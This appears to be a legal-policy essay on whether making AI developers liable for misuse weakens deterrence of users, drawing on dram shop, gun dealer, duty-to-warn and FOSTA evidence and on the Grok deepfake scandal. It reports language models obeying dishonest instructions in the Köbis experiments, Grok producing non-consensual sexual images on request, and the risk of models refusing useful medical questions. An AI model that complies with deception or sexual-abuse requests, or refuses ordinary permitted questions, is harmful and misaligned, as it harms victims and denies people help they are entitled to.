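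The wider literature doesn't settle how much civil damages deter. Van Rooij and Brownlee examined reviews covering medical malpractice, car accidents, products, workplaces, pollution and company directors, and found conclusive evidence of deterrence only for directors' liability to shareholders. In the other areas, they concluded that the studies can't show whether lawsuits deter. Their chapter left out surveys and laboratory experiments. Company directors are easy to find, and they are richer and better advised than most AI users, so one would expect the threat of damages to work best on people like them.

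### The chance of being caught and the size of the bill

Criminologists have studied deliberate wrongdoers much more than tort scholars have. In a 2013 review of deterrence research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime far more than the severity of punishment. Longer prison sentences seem to deter little additional crime, while visible policing that makes arrest more likely can reduce crime.

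Sharing damages with a toolmaker and facing a lower chance of having to pay can leave a misuser with the same expected cost. Suppose one wealthy fraudster has a 10% chance of having to pay $300,000, because a court assigned the other 70% of the fault to the cloning service. A second fraudster would owe the full $1,000,000 but has only a 3% chance of paying, because his victim settled for suing the service. Each has an expected loss of $30,000. If people respond more to certainty than to severity, the second fraudster is less deterred. Toolmaker liability would then weaken deterrence more by drawing attention away from misusers than by reducing what they owe, and better records would help more than a larger judgment.

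Sweden's file-sharing law fits this pattern, since its effect faded once people saw that nobody was being punished. France's warnings suggest a limit, because even a certain penalty deters little if it is trivial. A civil judgment is also trivial to a fraudster with no assets, so the chance of arrest is what matters to him.

Nagin's conclusion comes mainly from ordinary crime in places with working police forces. It may not apply to a man running voice scams from another country, whose chance of arrest is close to zero whether or not the AI company is liable, and who might not notice a small increase. It probably applies better to someone who makes fake sexual images of a classmate or former partner, since he lives nearby and police can trace him through his account.

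### Letting the machine do the cheating

Sharing a task with a machine might weaken a person's conscience even if it doesn't reduce his legal liability. In a 2025 study, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people report the result of a die roll, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. In some versions, they instead delegated the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal between accuracy and profit, and at most about 16% chose full honesty.

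How much people cheat when they delegate to a machine seems to depend on how explicitly they have to ask for dishonesty. People who had to give the machine exact rules cheated less than those who could give it a vague goal, because the vague goal got them the money without their asking for a lie. In further experiments, language models were much more likely than human assistants to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it.

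The experiments by Köbis and colleagues show that moral distance can appear even when no developer shares liability. Shielding developers wouldn't remove it, because it came from the way people gave their instructions. The experiments can't show whether people cheat more when an AI company is also responsible, because no participant faced a lawsuit and no developer shared any damages.

A scammer who types a plea for bail money for a cloned voice to read has to spell out the lie, so vagueness does little to help him. Vague instructions are a greater risk when a salesman tells an AI agent to hit a monthly target by whatever means it finds. He may suspect that the agent will mislead elderly customers and prefer not to ask. If he alone is liable, he has a reason to ask, provided he expects the lies to be traced back to him. If the developer is also liable, it has a reason to build an agent that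 refuses such open-ended orders or makes him specify what he will allow.

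## What happened when intermediaries were made liable

A user who takes no extra care can still do less damage if the business he depends on refuses to serve him. The laboratory experiments left this out because nobody in them could turn a wrongdoer away. Bars, gun dealers, therapists and websites can turn people away, and American courts and lawmakers have threatened all four with liability for what their customers or patients did. Those people remained criminally liable, so these cases show what happens when the law holds a business liable as well as the wrongdoer.

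### Bars and drunk drivers

Most American states have dram shop laws, which let the victims of a drunk driver sue the bar that served him. The bar is liable only if he was underage or already drunk when it served him. If he was drunk, the victim also has to show that the server knew or should have known.

In 2011, Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of dram shop liability laws in *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives*. Ten of the studies compared American states between 1982 and 1995, adjusting for differences such as other alcohol policies. Six of them measured alcohol-related road deaths and found a median fall of 6.4%, ranging from 3.7% to 11.3%. Studies of all road deaths, including those of sober drivers, found a smaller median fall of 4.8%.

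Most of the studies analyzed the same states in the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Many states were also raising the drinking age and toughening their drunk-driving laws at the time. The researchers tried to separate these effects, but they could not easily adjust for a change in public attitudes that produced both the laws and the safer driving.

Two Texas lawsuits allow a different kind of test because they began on known dates. In January 1983 and November 1984, families of people killed in drunk-driving crashes sued the places that had served the drivers, and newspapers and the alcohol trade press covered both cases. Alexander Wagenaar and Harold Holder tracked single-vehicle nighttime crashes that caused injuries, a common stand-in for drunk driving. Compared with the 47 other mainland states, these crashes fell 6.6% after the first suit and a further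 5.3% after the second, about 11.5% in all.

Crashes fell when the families filed the suits, before any jury had ordered a bar to pay. Part of the drop soon faded, but a smaller, lasting drop developed gradually. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect of either suit could be below 1%. Falling oil prices hurt the Texas economy in the 1980s, which may also have reduced crashes by keeping some people at home.

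Rammohan and colleagues cite a survey that helps explain the result. Bar staff served alcohol more responsibly where they faced a greater threat of lawsuits, but the level of police enforcement made little difference. Studies of enforcement campaigns had inconsistent results. In one Michigan county, bars served fewer actors who pretended to be drunk after the police announced undercover visits. After a similar campaign in Washington State, sales to such actors rose by 83% relative to other bars, although arrests of drunk drivers who had last drunk in the targeted bars fell by 31%.

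The effect of liability may be weaker today. Since the late 1990s, after most of the studies ended, many states have capped damages or required stronger evidence. Many owners also carry liability insurance, which could make them less cautious, though Rammohan and colleagues found no research on whether it does.

The Community Preventive Services Task Force, which commissioned the review, recommended dram shop liability based on strong evidence. Its *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption* (2010) reports that the panel "identified no evidence" of potential harms, which is weaker than evidence that there were none. For example, nobody seems to have checked whether drinkers refused by a bar went on drinking elsewhere.

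### Whether the drivers took less care

Drunk driving remained a crime in every state, and a bar's liability did not shorten anyone's sentence. Victims could also still sue the driver. The amount he owed them depended on how the state divided damages, which the studies did not compare across states. In Michigan, a victim who sues a bar must also sue the drunk driver and keep him in the case until it ends. Other states could copy this rule if they worry that victims will drop the driver once they have a richer defendant.

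Two of the 11 studies used telephone surveys to look at drinkers' own behavior. According to the review's evidence table, the Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, Stout and colleagues found that the odds of a drinker driving after drinking were about 4% lower in states with dram shop liability. The odds of heavy drinking were about 1% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sloan and colleagues also found no clear effect on binge drinking.

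These surveys suggest that drunk driving fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if sharing the blame with a bar had made drivers careless. But the surveys don't separate drivers' own caution from the effect of bartenders refusing to keep serving them, and people may underreport drunk driving to an interviewer.

The same studies contain better evidence for critics of upstream liability. Stout and colleagues found more heavy drinking and drunk driving in states that let adult drinkers sue the bar for their own injuries. Sloan and colleagues found more binge drinking where no-fault insurance laws stopped crash victims from suing the driver. Both results fit Cohen and Dehejia's findings on no-fault laws.

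Drinkers therefore seem to respond to rules that protect them from the consequences of their own conduct. Letting the victim also sue the bar doesn't protect the driver unless it reduces what the driver owes. The equivalent mistake in AI law would be to let a brokerage that sent investors a letter without checking it recover its own losses from the developer.

### Gun dealers and straw buyers

A felon in the United States can't legally buy a gun from a licensed dealer, so he may ask someone with a clean record to buy it for him. This is a straw purchase, and both commit a crime. A dealer who knowingly makes the sale also breaks the law, but many dealers can claim they noticed nothing.

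In the late 1990s, Chicago, Detroit and Gary ran undercover stings on suspect gun dealers and then sued them. Webster (2003) reports that of the dozen dealers whose guns most often turned up in crimes, the Chicago police caught many making blatantly illegal sales.

*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster and colleagues, 2006) assessed the crackdown by counting the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their sale in a shop. A gun recovered that soon after sale has probably passed through a straw buyer. In Chicago the flow of these guns dropped abruptly by 46.4% (plausible range 30.5% to 58.6%). In Detroit it fell gradually, which makes the cause less certain, and in Gary it didn't change significantly. Comparison cities had no matching fall at the time of the Chicago and Detroit stings.

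The Chicago result is large, but the threat of damages can't explain all of it. The police stings, the publicity and the city's lawsuit came close together, federal agents investigated the dealers, and several dealers were prosecuted. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's suit in 2004, so the dealers who changed their practices were responding to the threat of a judgment that the city never won. Texas bars had reacted to lawsuits in much the same way.

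The study also measured the supply of new guns, not the number of shootings. The average gun recovered from a crime in Pennsylvania had been sold seven years earlier. Criminals who couldn't get a new gun through a straw buyer might have bought an older one on the street or stolen one, and a count of new guns would miss that.

New York City later tried a similar approach on dealers in other states. Webster (2025) describes in *Expert Report* how the city caught 24 dealers agreeing to obvious straw purchases. All 24 settled and agreed to follow safer sales practices under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of them and found that the New York police became 82% less likely to recover a gun they had sold.

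That figure probably overstates the effect. The city chose these dealers because many of their guns had turned up in trafficking cases, and an unusually bad record tends to improve somewhat even without intervention. Webster had records for fewer than half of the dealers, and wrote this account as a paid expert for Philadelphia in its lawsuit against two gun shops. Still, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a fall of 82%.

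Webster's account of a Milwaukee gun shop suggests that publicity alone can change how a dealer behaves. In 1999 the public learned that police had traced more crime guns to this shop than to any other in the country. Within days its owners stopped selling the cheap handguns that criminals favored. The number of its guns that police recovered from someone other than the buyer within a year of sale fell by 66%. After Congress restricted the release of this tracing data in 2003, that number rose by 203%. Other dealers in the area saw no similar changes, so the shop's former customers do not seem to have simply moved to its competitors.

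None of these studies counted how many straw buyers the police caught. The Philadelphia case at least shows that suing a shop doesn't have to distract prosecutors from its customers. According to Webster, prosecutors charged at least 19 straw buyers over 49 guns bought from one of the two shops between 2018 and early 2024. The city is now using the records of those cases to support its suit against the shop.

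American cities' ability to repeat the experiment depends on their state. Gary's lawsuit, which grew out of undercover purchases that Capital B describes, lasted 27 years. Indiana Public Media's *Gary’s 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision* (2026) reports that it ended in May 2026, when Indiana's Supreme Court left in force a 2024 law that lets only the state attorney general bring such cases. Legislators had made the law retroactive so that it covered Gary's suit, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court declines to reopen Gary lawsuit against gun manufacturers*.

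New York, by contrast, allows suits against gun makers, wholesalers and dealers whose sales endanger the public. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to the law (Stempel 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*). Chicago is again suing a dealer, this time one in Indiana. The store has announced it will close, according to *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers* by Everytown Law, part of the gun control group Everytown.

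### Therapists who must warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police questioned him and let him go. Two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. A jury convicted him, but a higher court overturned the verdict because of a faulty jury instruction. Tarasoff's parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which can mean warning them.

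Many other states followed. Some require therapists to warn a potential victim, and others only allow them to break confidentiality. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used these differences to estimate the rules' effect on homicides. He compared the change in each state's homicide rate after it adopted a rule with the change in other states over the same period. Where the duty was mandatory, the homicide rate rose by 0.4, presumably per 100,000 people, or 5%.

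Edwards suggests that therapists' duty to warn potential victims drives away potentially violent patients. A man who thinks about killing his wife may not tell a therapist if he knows the therapist has to warn her, or he may not see a therapist at all. Either way, he misses treatment that might have calmed him. Therapists could make matters worse by turning away patients who seem violent or by not asking about violent thoughts.

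Edwards reports that the result held up under several checks. But states adopted these duties mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, when crack cocaine was raising homicide rates at different times in different places. That makes it hard to isolate the effect of the duties by comparing states.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Jeffrey Swanson, who studies violence and mental illness, has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for about 4% of violence in the United States. A 5% rise in all homicides would exceed that share. Many people who see therapists have no serious mental illness, so a 5% rise isn't impossible, but it would require a great many potential killers to know about the law and avoid therapy because of it. A rise in homicides also doesn't show by itself that patients stayed away from therapy.

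The proposed mechanism deserves attention even if the true effect is smaller than 5%. A drunk customer turned away from a bar has less to drink, but a dangerous patient who loses his therapist loses the treatment most likely to stop him. The duty may also make him harder to catch, because if it leads him to keep a threat to himself, nobody can warn the victim.

### Websites and the end of Backpage

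In 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. It removed some of the protection that Section 230 had given websites and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence rises to 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or if the operator recklessly disregards that he is contributing to sex trafficking. Victims of these aggravated offenses can sue for damages.

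Three years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the results in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It reported that buyers and sellers had spread across many sites, none of them dominant. Many operators had moved their web servers, hosting and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe, to escape American prosecution. Some buyers and sellers moved to boards where buyers review prostitutes, and others to "sugar dating" sites, where one person pays another for a relationship. FBI documents also point to growing use of social media and dating apps.

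The move made the police's work harder. Federal officials told GAO that requests for evidence through foreign governments can take months or years. On social media, traffickers can hide behind false names and encrypted or disappearing messages. The FBI wrote in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators had decreased significantly. FBI officials said that their agents had known how to work with Backpage, the largest site for selling sex, and that the company generally responded to legal requests for information.

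FOSTA may not have caused these changes. Federal authorities seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, and the president signed FOSTA five days later. GAO concluded that nobody can trace the changes to either event. The loss of cooperation that the FBI described came from the seizure, since Backpage could no longer answer requests. FOSTA probably had more to do with other operators' decision to leave the country, but the seizure would have frightened them too.

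Prosecutors also rarely used the new law. From 2014 through 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled such websites, mostly under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. By March 2021 they had brought only one case for an aggravated offense under FOSTA, against the owner of the website CityXGuide. No court had awarded a victim damages under the law, and a judge had dismissed the one civil suit that GAO identified.

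No one knows whether trafficking rose or fell. New federal trafficking cases had been falling since 2015, before either event, largely because the Justice Department was bringing fewer of them. A drop in prosecutions could mean fewer crimes or fewer arrests, and it is especially hard to tell which when the police say they have lost evidence.

Backpage had grown because buyers and sellers moved there after the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. The market stayed in one place, where the FBI could obtain records. After 2018 there was no obvious single replacement, and many of the alternatives were out of the FBI's reach.

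### Why a liable company may stop looking

A company can also respond to liability by learning less about its customers. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, analyzes companies whose employees commit crimes at work. Courts can punish an American company for an employee's crime even if managers tried to prevent it. Most people assumed this would make companies police their staff more closely.

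Arlen showed that policing employees has two opposite effects on the penalties a company expects to pay. It deters some crimes, but it also uncovers crimes that the government might have missed, and the company is liable for those. If the increase in detected crimes outweighs the deterrence, a company that polices more will pay more. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the company then pays more for each crime it uncovers.

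The same problem can arise with customers. In the earlier example, a voice-cloning service's customers commit 100 frauds of $1 million each, and the service could prevent 60 of them by spending $10 million on identity checks and screening. That calculation assumed every victim could trace the fraud to the service. Suppose instead that only 20% can, but that screening creates records that raise this to 60%.

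Without screening, the service expects to pay for 20 frauds, or $20 million. With screening, it expects to pay $24 million for 60% of the remaining 40 frauds, plus $10 million for the screening itself. A strictly liable service would therefore choose not to screen, although spending $10 million on screening would prevent $60 million of losses.

Strict liability can be worse than no liability. Suppose screening would also bring the service $12 million of extra business from customers who value its reputation. With no liability, the service would screen and gain $2 million. Under strict liability, screening would add $14 million to its costs and bring in only $12 million, so it would not screen.

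Several rules avoid this result. The table gives the service's expected costs under each of them, leaving out the reputation benefit.

| Rule | Cost without screening | Cost with screening | Does the service screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for every traced fraud | $20 million | $34 million | No |
| Liability only if the service failed to screen | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Victims can't use the screening records against the service | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
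| Damages cut to a third for a service that screened | $20 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Damages raised to make up for frauds that nobody traces | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |

The second row is a negligence rule. It gives the service the clearest reason to screen, but a court has to decide how much screening is enough, and the victims of the remaining 40 frauds get nothing from the service. According to the Community Guide, some dram shop laws work this way, letting a bar escape liability by proving that it followed good serving practices.

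In the third row, the service has a legal privilege for whatever its own checks uncover. Police and victims could still use the records against the fraudster, which is what victims most need if he has any money. The privilege is difficult to apply because a lawyer who learns from the records that the service made the recording can often find other proof.

Under the rule in the fourth row, a company that looked for wrongdoing gets a reduced penalty. Arlen and Kraakman argued in 1997 for combining a large default penalty with reductions for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. The reduction has to be big enough to offset the greater chance of being caught that comes with looking, and a court would have to estimate that chance. A court would need the same estimate to apply the rule in the last row, which would produce damages of up to $5 million for a $1 million fraud and could bankrupt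 a small company.

Lawmakers can also punish a company for failing to report. The Bank Secrecy Act requires American banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, and GAO notes that willful failures can bring civil and criminal penalties. A bank that finds a suspected trafficker is therefore safer reporting him than keeping quiet. This works only if the law also requires banks to look, since they could otherwise avoid having to report by not looking. The economist Előd Takáts has argued that heavy fines also lead banks to report harmless transactions to protect themselves, which makes it harder for investigators to spot the serious ones.

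Arlen's problem helps explain some of the four cases. A therapist's duty arises from what he learns in sessions, which gives him a reason to avoid the subject of violence. Backpage employed moderators to check its advertisements, and prosecutors used the moderators' work as evidence against the site's operators, whom they accused of cleaning up advertisements for prostitution and publishing them anyway. Even an honest operator who read the indictment might have concluded that it was safer to have no moderators. Dram shop laws mostly avoid the problem because a bar is liable for serving a customer it should have known was drunk, so ignoring the signs is no defense.

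### What separates the bars from the websites

| Intermediary | Change in harm | Where the wrongdoer could go instead | Was he easier to catch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 6.4% fewer alcohol-related road deaths (median) | Another bar under the same law, or home | Not measured |
| Gun dealers | 46.4% fewer new guns reaching criminals in Chicago, no significant change in Gary | Older, stolen or street guns | Not measured |
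| Therapists | 5% more homicides where the duty was mandatory | No therapist at all | Probably harder, if patients kept quiet |
| Websites | Unknown | Foreign sites and social media | Harder, according to the FBI |

The ease of moving elsewhere explains much of the difference. A drunk customer who leaves one bar in Texas for another is still in a bar that can be sued, and bars in other countries are too far away for an evening out. A website can move its servers to Europe and keep serving the same customers. Gun buyers are somewhere in between. A survey in Baltimore that Webster cites found that nearly a third of people on parole or probation who had bought guns illegally knew of particular shops where straw purchases were easy. Buyers like these seek out careless dealers, so a city that disciplines only a few of its dealers may send buyers to the others, although that doesn't seem to have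 happened in Milwaukee.

It also matters whether the wrongdoer needs the intermediary to do harm or is less dangerous because of it. Alcohol makes a driver dangerous and a gun makes a felon more dangerous, so refusing to sell either one reduces the risk. Therapy makes patients less dangerous, so a rule that scares them away increases the risk. Backpage helped traffickers find buyers but also helped the FBI find traffickers, so shutting it down removed both the market and the records.

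A third difference is what the intermediary can observe. A bartender can see that a man is slurring his words, and a gun dealer can see that a woman is paying for ten pistols with someone else's cash, even if neither customer admits anything. A therapist depends almost entirely on what the patient chooses to tell him, and the patient can respond to the law by saying less.

Some of the apparent pattern may come from differences in the quality of the evidence. Economists studied bars repeatedly over more than a decade. The therapist result rests on one study with a surprisingly large effect, and nobody has measured the harm in the website case. The evidence does not show that liability for websites increased trafficking, and the Chicago figure does not show a reduction in murders.

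The four cases also provide little evidence about strict liability. Bars, dealers and therapists faced lawsuits over their own carelessness or more serious misconduct, and FOSTA punishes operators who intend to promote prostitution. The success of dram shop laws is therefore evidence for making a company pay when it ignores obvious signs of danger, but not when it has taken every reasonable precaution.

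A hosted voice-cloning service, like a bartender, can see warning signs and refuse to serve. But as with a website, the fraudster can switch to a foreign competitor in seconds, and the police then lose the account records the American company would have kept. Liability is most likely to reduce fraud if it covers the foreign services that Americans can easily reach and rewards the American company for keeping those records.

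## AI misuse: who is caught, who is sued and where misusers go

Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual pose. They are a better test than cloned-voice fraud of whether developer liability weakens deterrence, because the people who make them often know the victim and live where police can reach them. In 2026, officials and victims in Europe, Asia and the United States pursued one toolmaker over sexual deepfakes while police arrested its users.

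### The Grok images

In December 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began undressing real people in uploaded photographs when users asked it to, for example by changing their clothes to a transparent bikini. The results were far more explicit than the average AI model would produce, according to *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated that Grok made roughly three million sexualized images in 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour (Particle.news, *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X’s Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

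X first responded on January 3, when its safety account warned that X would permanently suspend offenders and work with the police where necessary. It said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X had announced no change to Grok itself. New terms of service, in force from January 15, made users responsible for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026). Musk argued in a January 14 post, reproduced in Datta's *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), that Grok makes images only when somebody asks for them.

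Opponents of upstream liability want roughly this rule, but X threatened only people who made illegal content, and many of the images were probably legal. For example, a bikini picture of an adult isn't an intimate image under American federal law. Punishment can't deter people who have committed no offense, so only a change to Grok could have stopped them. It was also unclear whether the user alone was responsible for the illegal images. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that for the first time the platform itself was generating non-consensual pornography at scale, and she thought the laws on child abuse images were the platform's biggest legal risk.

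Officials acted against the company. French ministers reported the images to prosecutors at the start of January, and India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Security Lapse Leads to Generation of Child Abuse Material*. On January 9 Nolan (2026) reported that xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers, which lawmakers and victims called insulting. On January 14 X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers. It also blocked all users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing restriction wasn't working yet.

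X changed Grok within two weeks of the first official complaint, after threats against users had failed to end the scandal. The timing suggests that pressure on the company led to the change, although bad publicity would also have pushed X to make it.

It is less clear how much the changes reduced the abuse. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok's platform still carried explicit fakes. Some of these may predate the restrictions, so the report is better evidence of poor moderation than of what Grok would still generate.

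Regulators have moved slowly since. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced the European Commission's investigation on January 26, and according to Vergnolle the investigation was still undecided in December.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the British regulator can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom opened the case on January 12 and had issued no provisional findings by mid-October. It found a separate flaw that let unverified accounts see some pornography. X fixed the flaw at once, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. In February, Ofcom (2026) also warned that the UK's Online Safety Act has limits in how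 it applies to AI chatbots.

### Arrests while the company was under investigation

Police acted against users sooner than regulators acted against X. In February they arrested Terry Harwood, the South Carolina man whom xAI later sued, on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In October Pennsylvania police charged a 41-year-old mall worker who, they say, used Grok to turn a teenage girl's photograph into abuse material, according to Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026). xAI says its own reports led to at least 244 arrests between January and mid-July 2026.

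This counts against Solowey's prediction that enforcement agencies will pursue the provider and neglect the user, but only for crimes like this one. Ofcom and the European Commission fine social networks, while a police department in Pennsylvania arrests people, so the two kinds of case never competed for the same staff. Solowey was writing about securities law, where a single agency can bring either kind of case and has to choose.

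Besides the arrests, xAI's complaint against Harwood, quoted in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (Brittain, 2026), lists 52,222 suspended accounts and 73,604 reports. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. Each offender's chance of arrest may be higher, since several reports can concern the same man and investigations take months. Some of the men may also live in countries where the police do nothing. xAI chose these numbers for a lawsuit in which it wanted to look vigilant. Without matching figures for 2025, they can't show whether the scandal made arrests more or less common.

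Private plaintiffs behaved more as Solowey expects. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March. A Wyoming woman later joined them, alleging that her stepfather had used Grok to make thousands of sexual images from a photograph of her as a child. She knew who he was, but the suit she joined is against the company. xAI has far more money than he is likely to have, and a court can order it to change Grok for everyone, which a judgment against him would not do.

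xAI's suit against Harwood adds a plaintiff that he would not otherwise have faced. The company wants damages and an order barring him from Grok for good, and it complains that he exposed it to "significant legal risk". If xAI could never be liable for what its users make, it would have less reason to sue him. But this is one suit against one man, out of more than 52,000 suspended accounts. As the recording industry found, suing people one at a time is expensive. Suits like this will deter others mainly through publicity, unless xAI brings many more of them.

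### Laws that bind both users and companies

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent, including a computer-generated one. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC enforces that duty.

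Under the act, a platform that is slow to remove a picture can face a penalty, and the man who posted it still faces the same prison term. Toolmaker liability sometimes reduces what a wrongdoer owes because a court divides damages between the two, but no court has to do that here.

The first conviction appears to have come in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal process, so X was not yet required to have one during the January scandal. The act covers publishing an image but not making one, so it leaves out a man who keeps a fake picture of an adult colleague on his own computer. Grok's account could post the finished picture in public, so a court might have to decide whether the publisher was the user who requested it or the company whose chatbot posted it.

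The European Union went further and restricted the tools. On December 2, 2026, it began banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its global annual sales (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

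According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a general image generator can stay on the market if it has adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. This resembles the negligence rule that gave the voice-cloning service its clearest reason to screen customers.

The ban also covers the use of such systems, but the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead. A separate EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. In a country that has not yet done so, the company that made the app could face a heavier penalty than the person who used it. This resembles the imbalance critics complain about, but it comes from a gap in the law on users, which the directive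 is meant to close.

The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but Sweden's file-sharing rules lost their effect once people saw that nobody was enforcing them. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban when the Commission hadn't yet finished the Grok case under the old rules. The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta how they stop these apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Those companies can't ignore Brussels as easily as a site operator abroad might.

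### How developers find misusers

Developers of hosted AI services have suspended misusers' accounts, reported misusers to the police and sued them. Suspension is the cheapest of these responses and by far the most common, but it is a weak penalty because a person with another email address can often open a new account.

Reports to the authorities matter more. American law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the national clearinghouse, and it protects the provider from most lawsuits over the report. It doesn't require the provider to look for the material. OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. Misuse surely grew by less than 79-fold in that year. More people were uploading images to ChatGPT and OpenAI was checking more of them, so the count depends as much on how hard a company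 looks as on how its customers behave.

Companies that don't look hard for misuse will find less of it. For most of 2025, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, while Grok had perhaps 80 million monthly users. A report of misuse is also useful only if it contains the evidence, and the plaintiffs suing xAI say one of the company's reports left it out.

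For other crimes, developers publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. It banned his accounts and passed technical details to the authorities. These reports help other companies watch for similar misuse, but they usually end when the account is closed and seldom include whether anyone went to prison.

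In a complaint unsealed in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and selling that access to others, who made fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft didn't know the defendants' names at first. A judge let the company seize a website the group depended on, and in February Microsoft named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

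Microsoft had reason to act even though the celebrities weren't suing it, because the group was stealing its service and embarrassing it. So a developer will sometimes pursue misusers without any threat of liability, particularly when they are also stealing from it. It has less reason to pursue a paying customer who harms a stranger, which is the case that worries Weil and other supporters of liability.

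The suit also shows how a developer can make misusers more likely to be caught. None of the women in those pictures could have traced a man in Vietnam through a stolen account, but Microsoft had the access logs and could afford lawyers.

### Whether liability would make developers look away

Liability could undo some of this work if it gives companies a reason not to investigate misuse. The most detailed argument that it will is in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

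Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favors a negligence standard for developers and calls the idea that they should owe nothing for foreseeable misuse indefensible. He rejects strict liability for misuse, giving the example of an AI tutor that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay because its tutor taught well. It would also push developers to make their models refuse useful questions, such as how much of a common medicine is safe to take, because some people who ask mean to harm themselves.

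Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a dangerous model. Courts already accept that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks they would treat an AI model the same way. If he is right, one of the main reasons for preferring strict liability is weaker than Weil suggests.

But his worry about evidence also applies to negligence. If a company tests its model for a dangerous use and a criminal later uses it that way, the victim's lawyer can use the test documents to show that the company knew the model was capable of the harm. Proof of knowledge can also bring punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has no such documents. Makers of drugs and cars are also tempted not to test, but regulators require many of them to test and disclose, and Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime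 for AI. Arlen's analysis of corporate crime was about companies that avoid examining their employees' conduct, and Ramakrishnan's version is about companies that avoid examining their own products.

The same incentive may affect how a company releases its model. Logs from a hosted service can show which model an attacker used, but if he downloaded the model, it may be impossible to prove which one it was. Suppose a developer that hosts its model expects customers to commit 100 frauds of $1 million each, of which victims can trace 50 to its model. If it releases the weights instead, there are 300 frauds, but victims can trace only 15.

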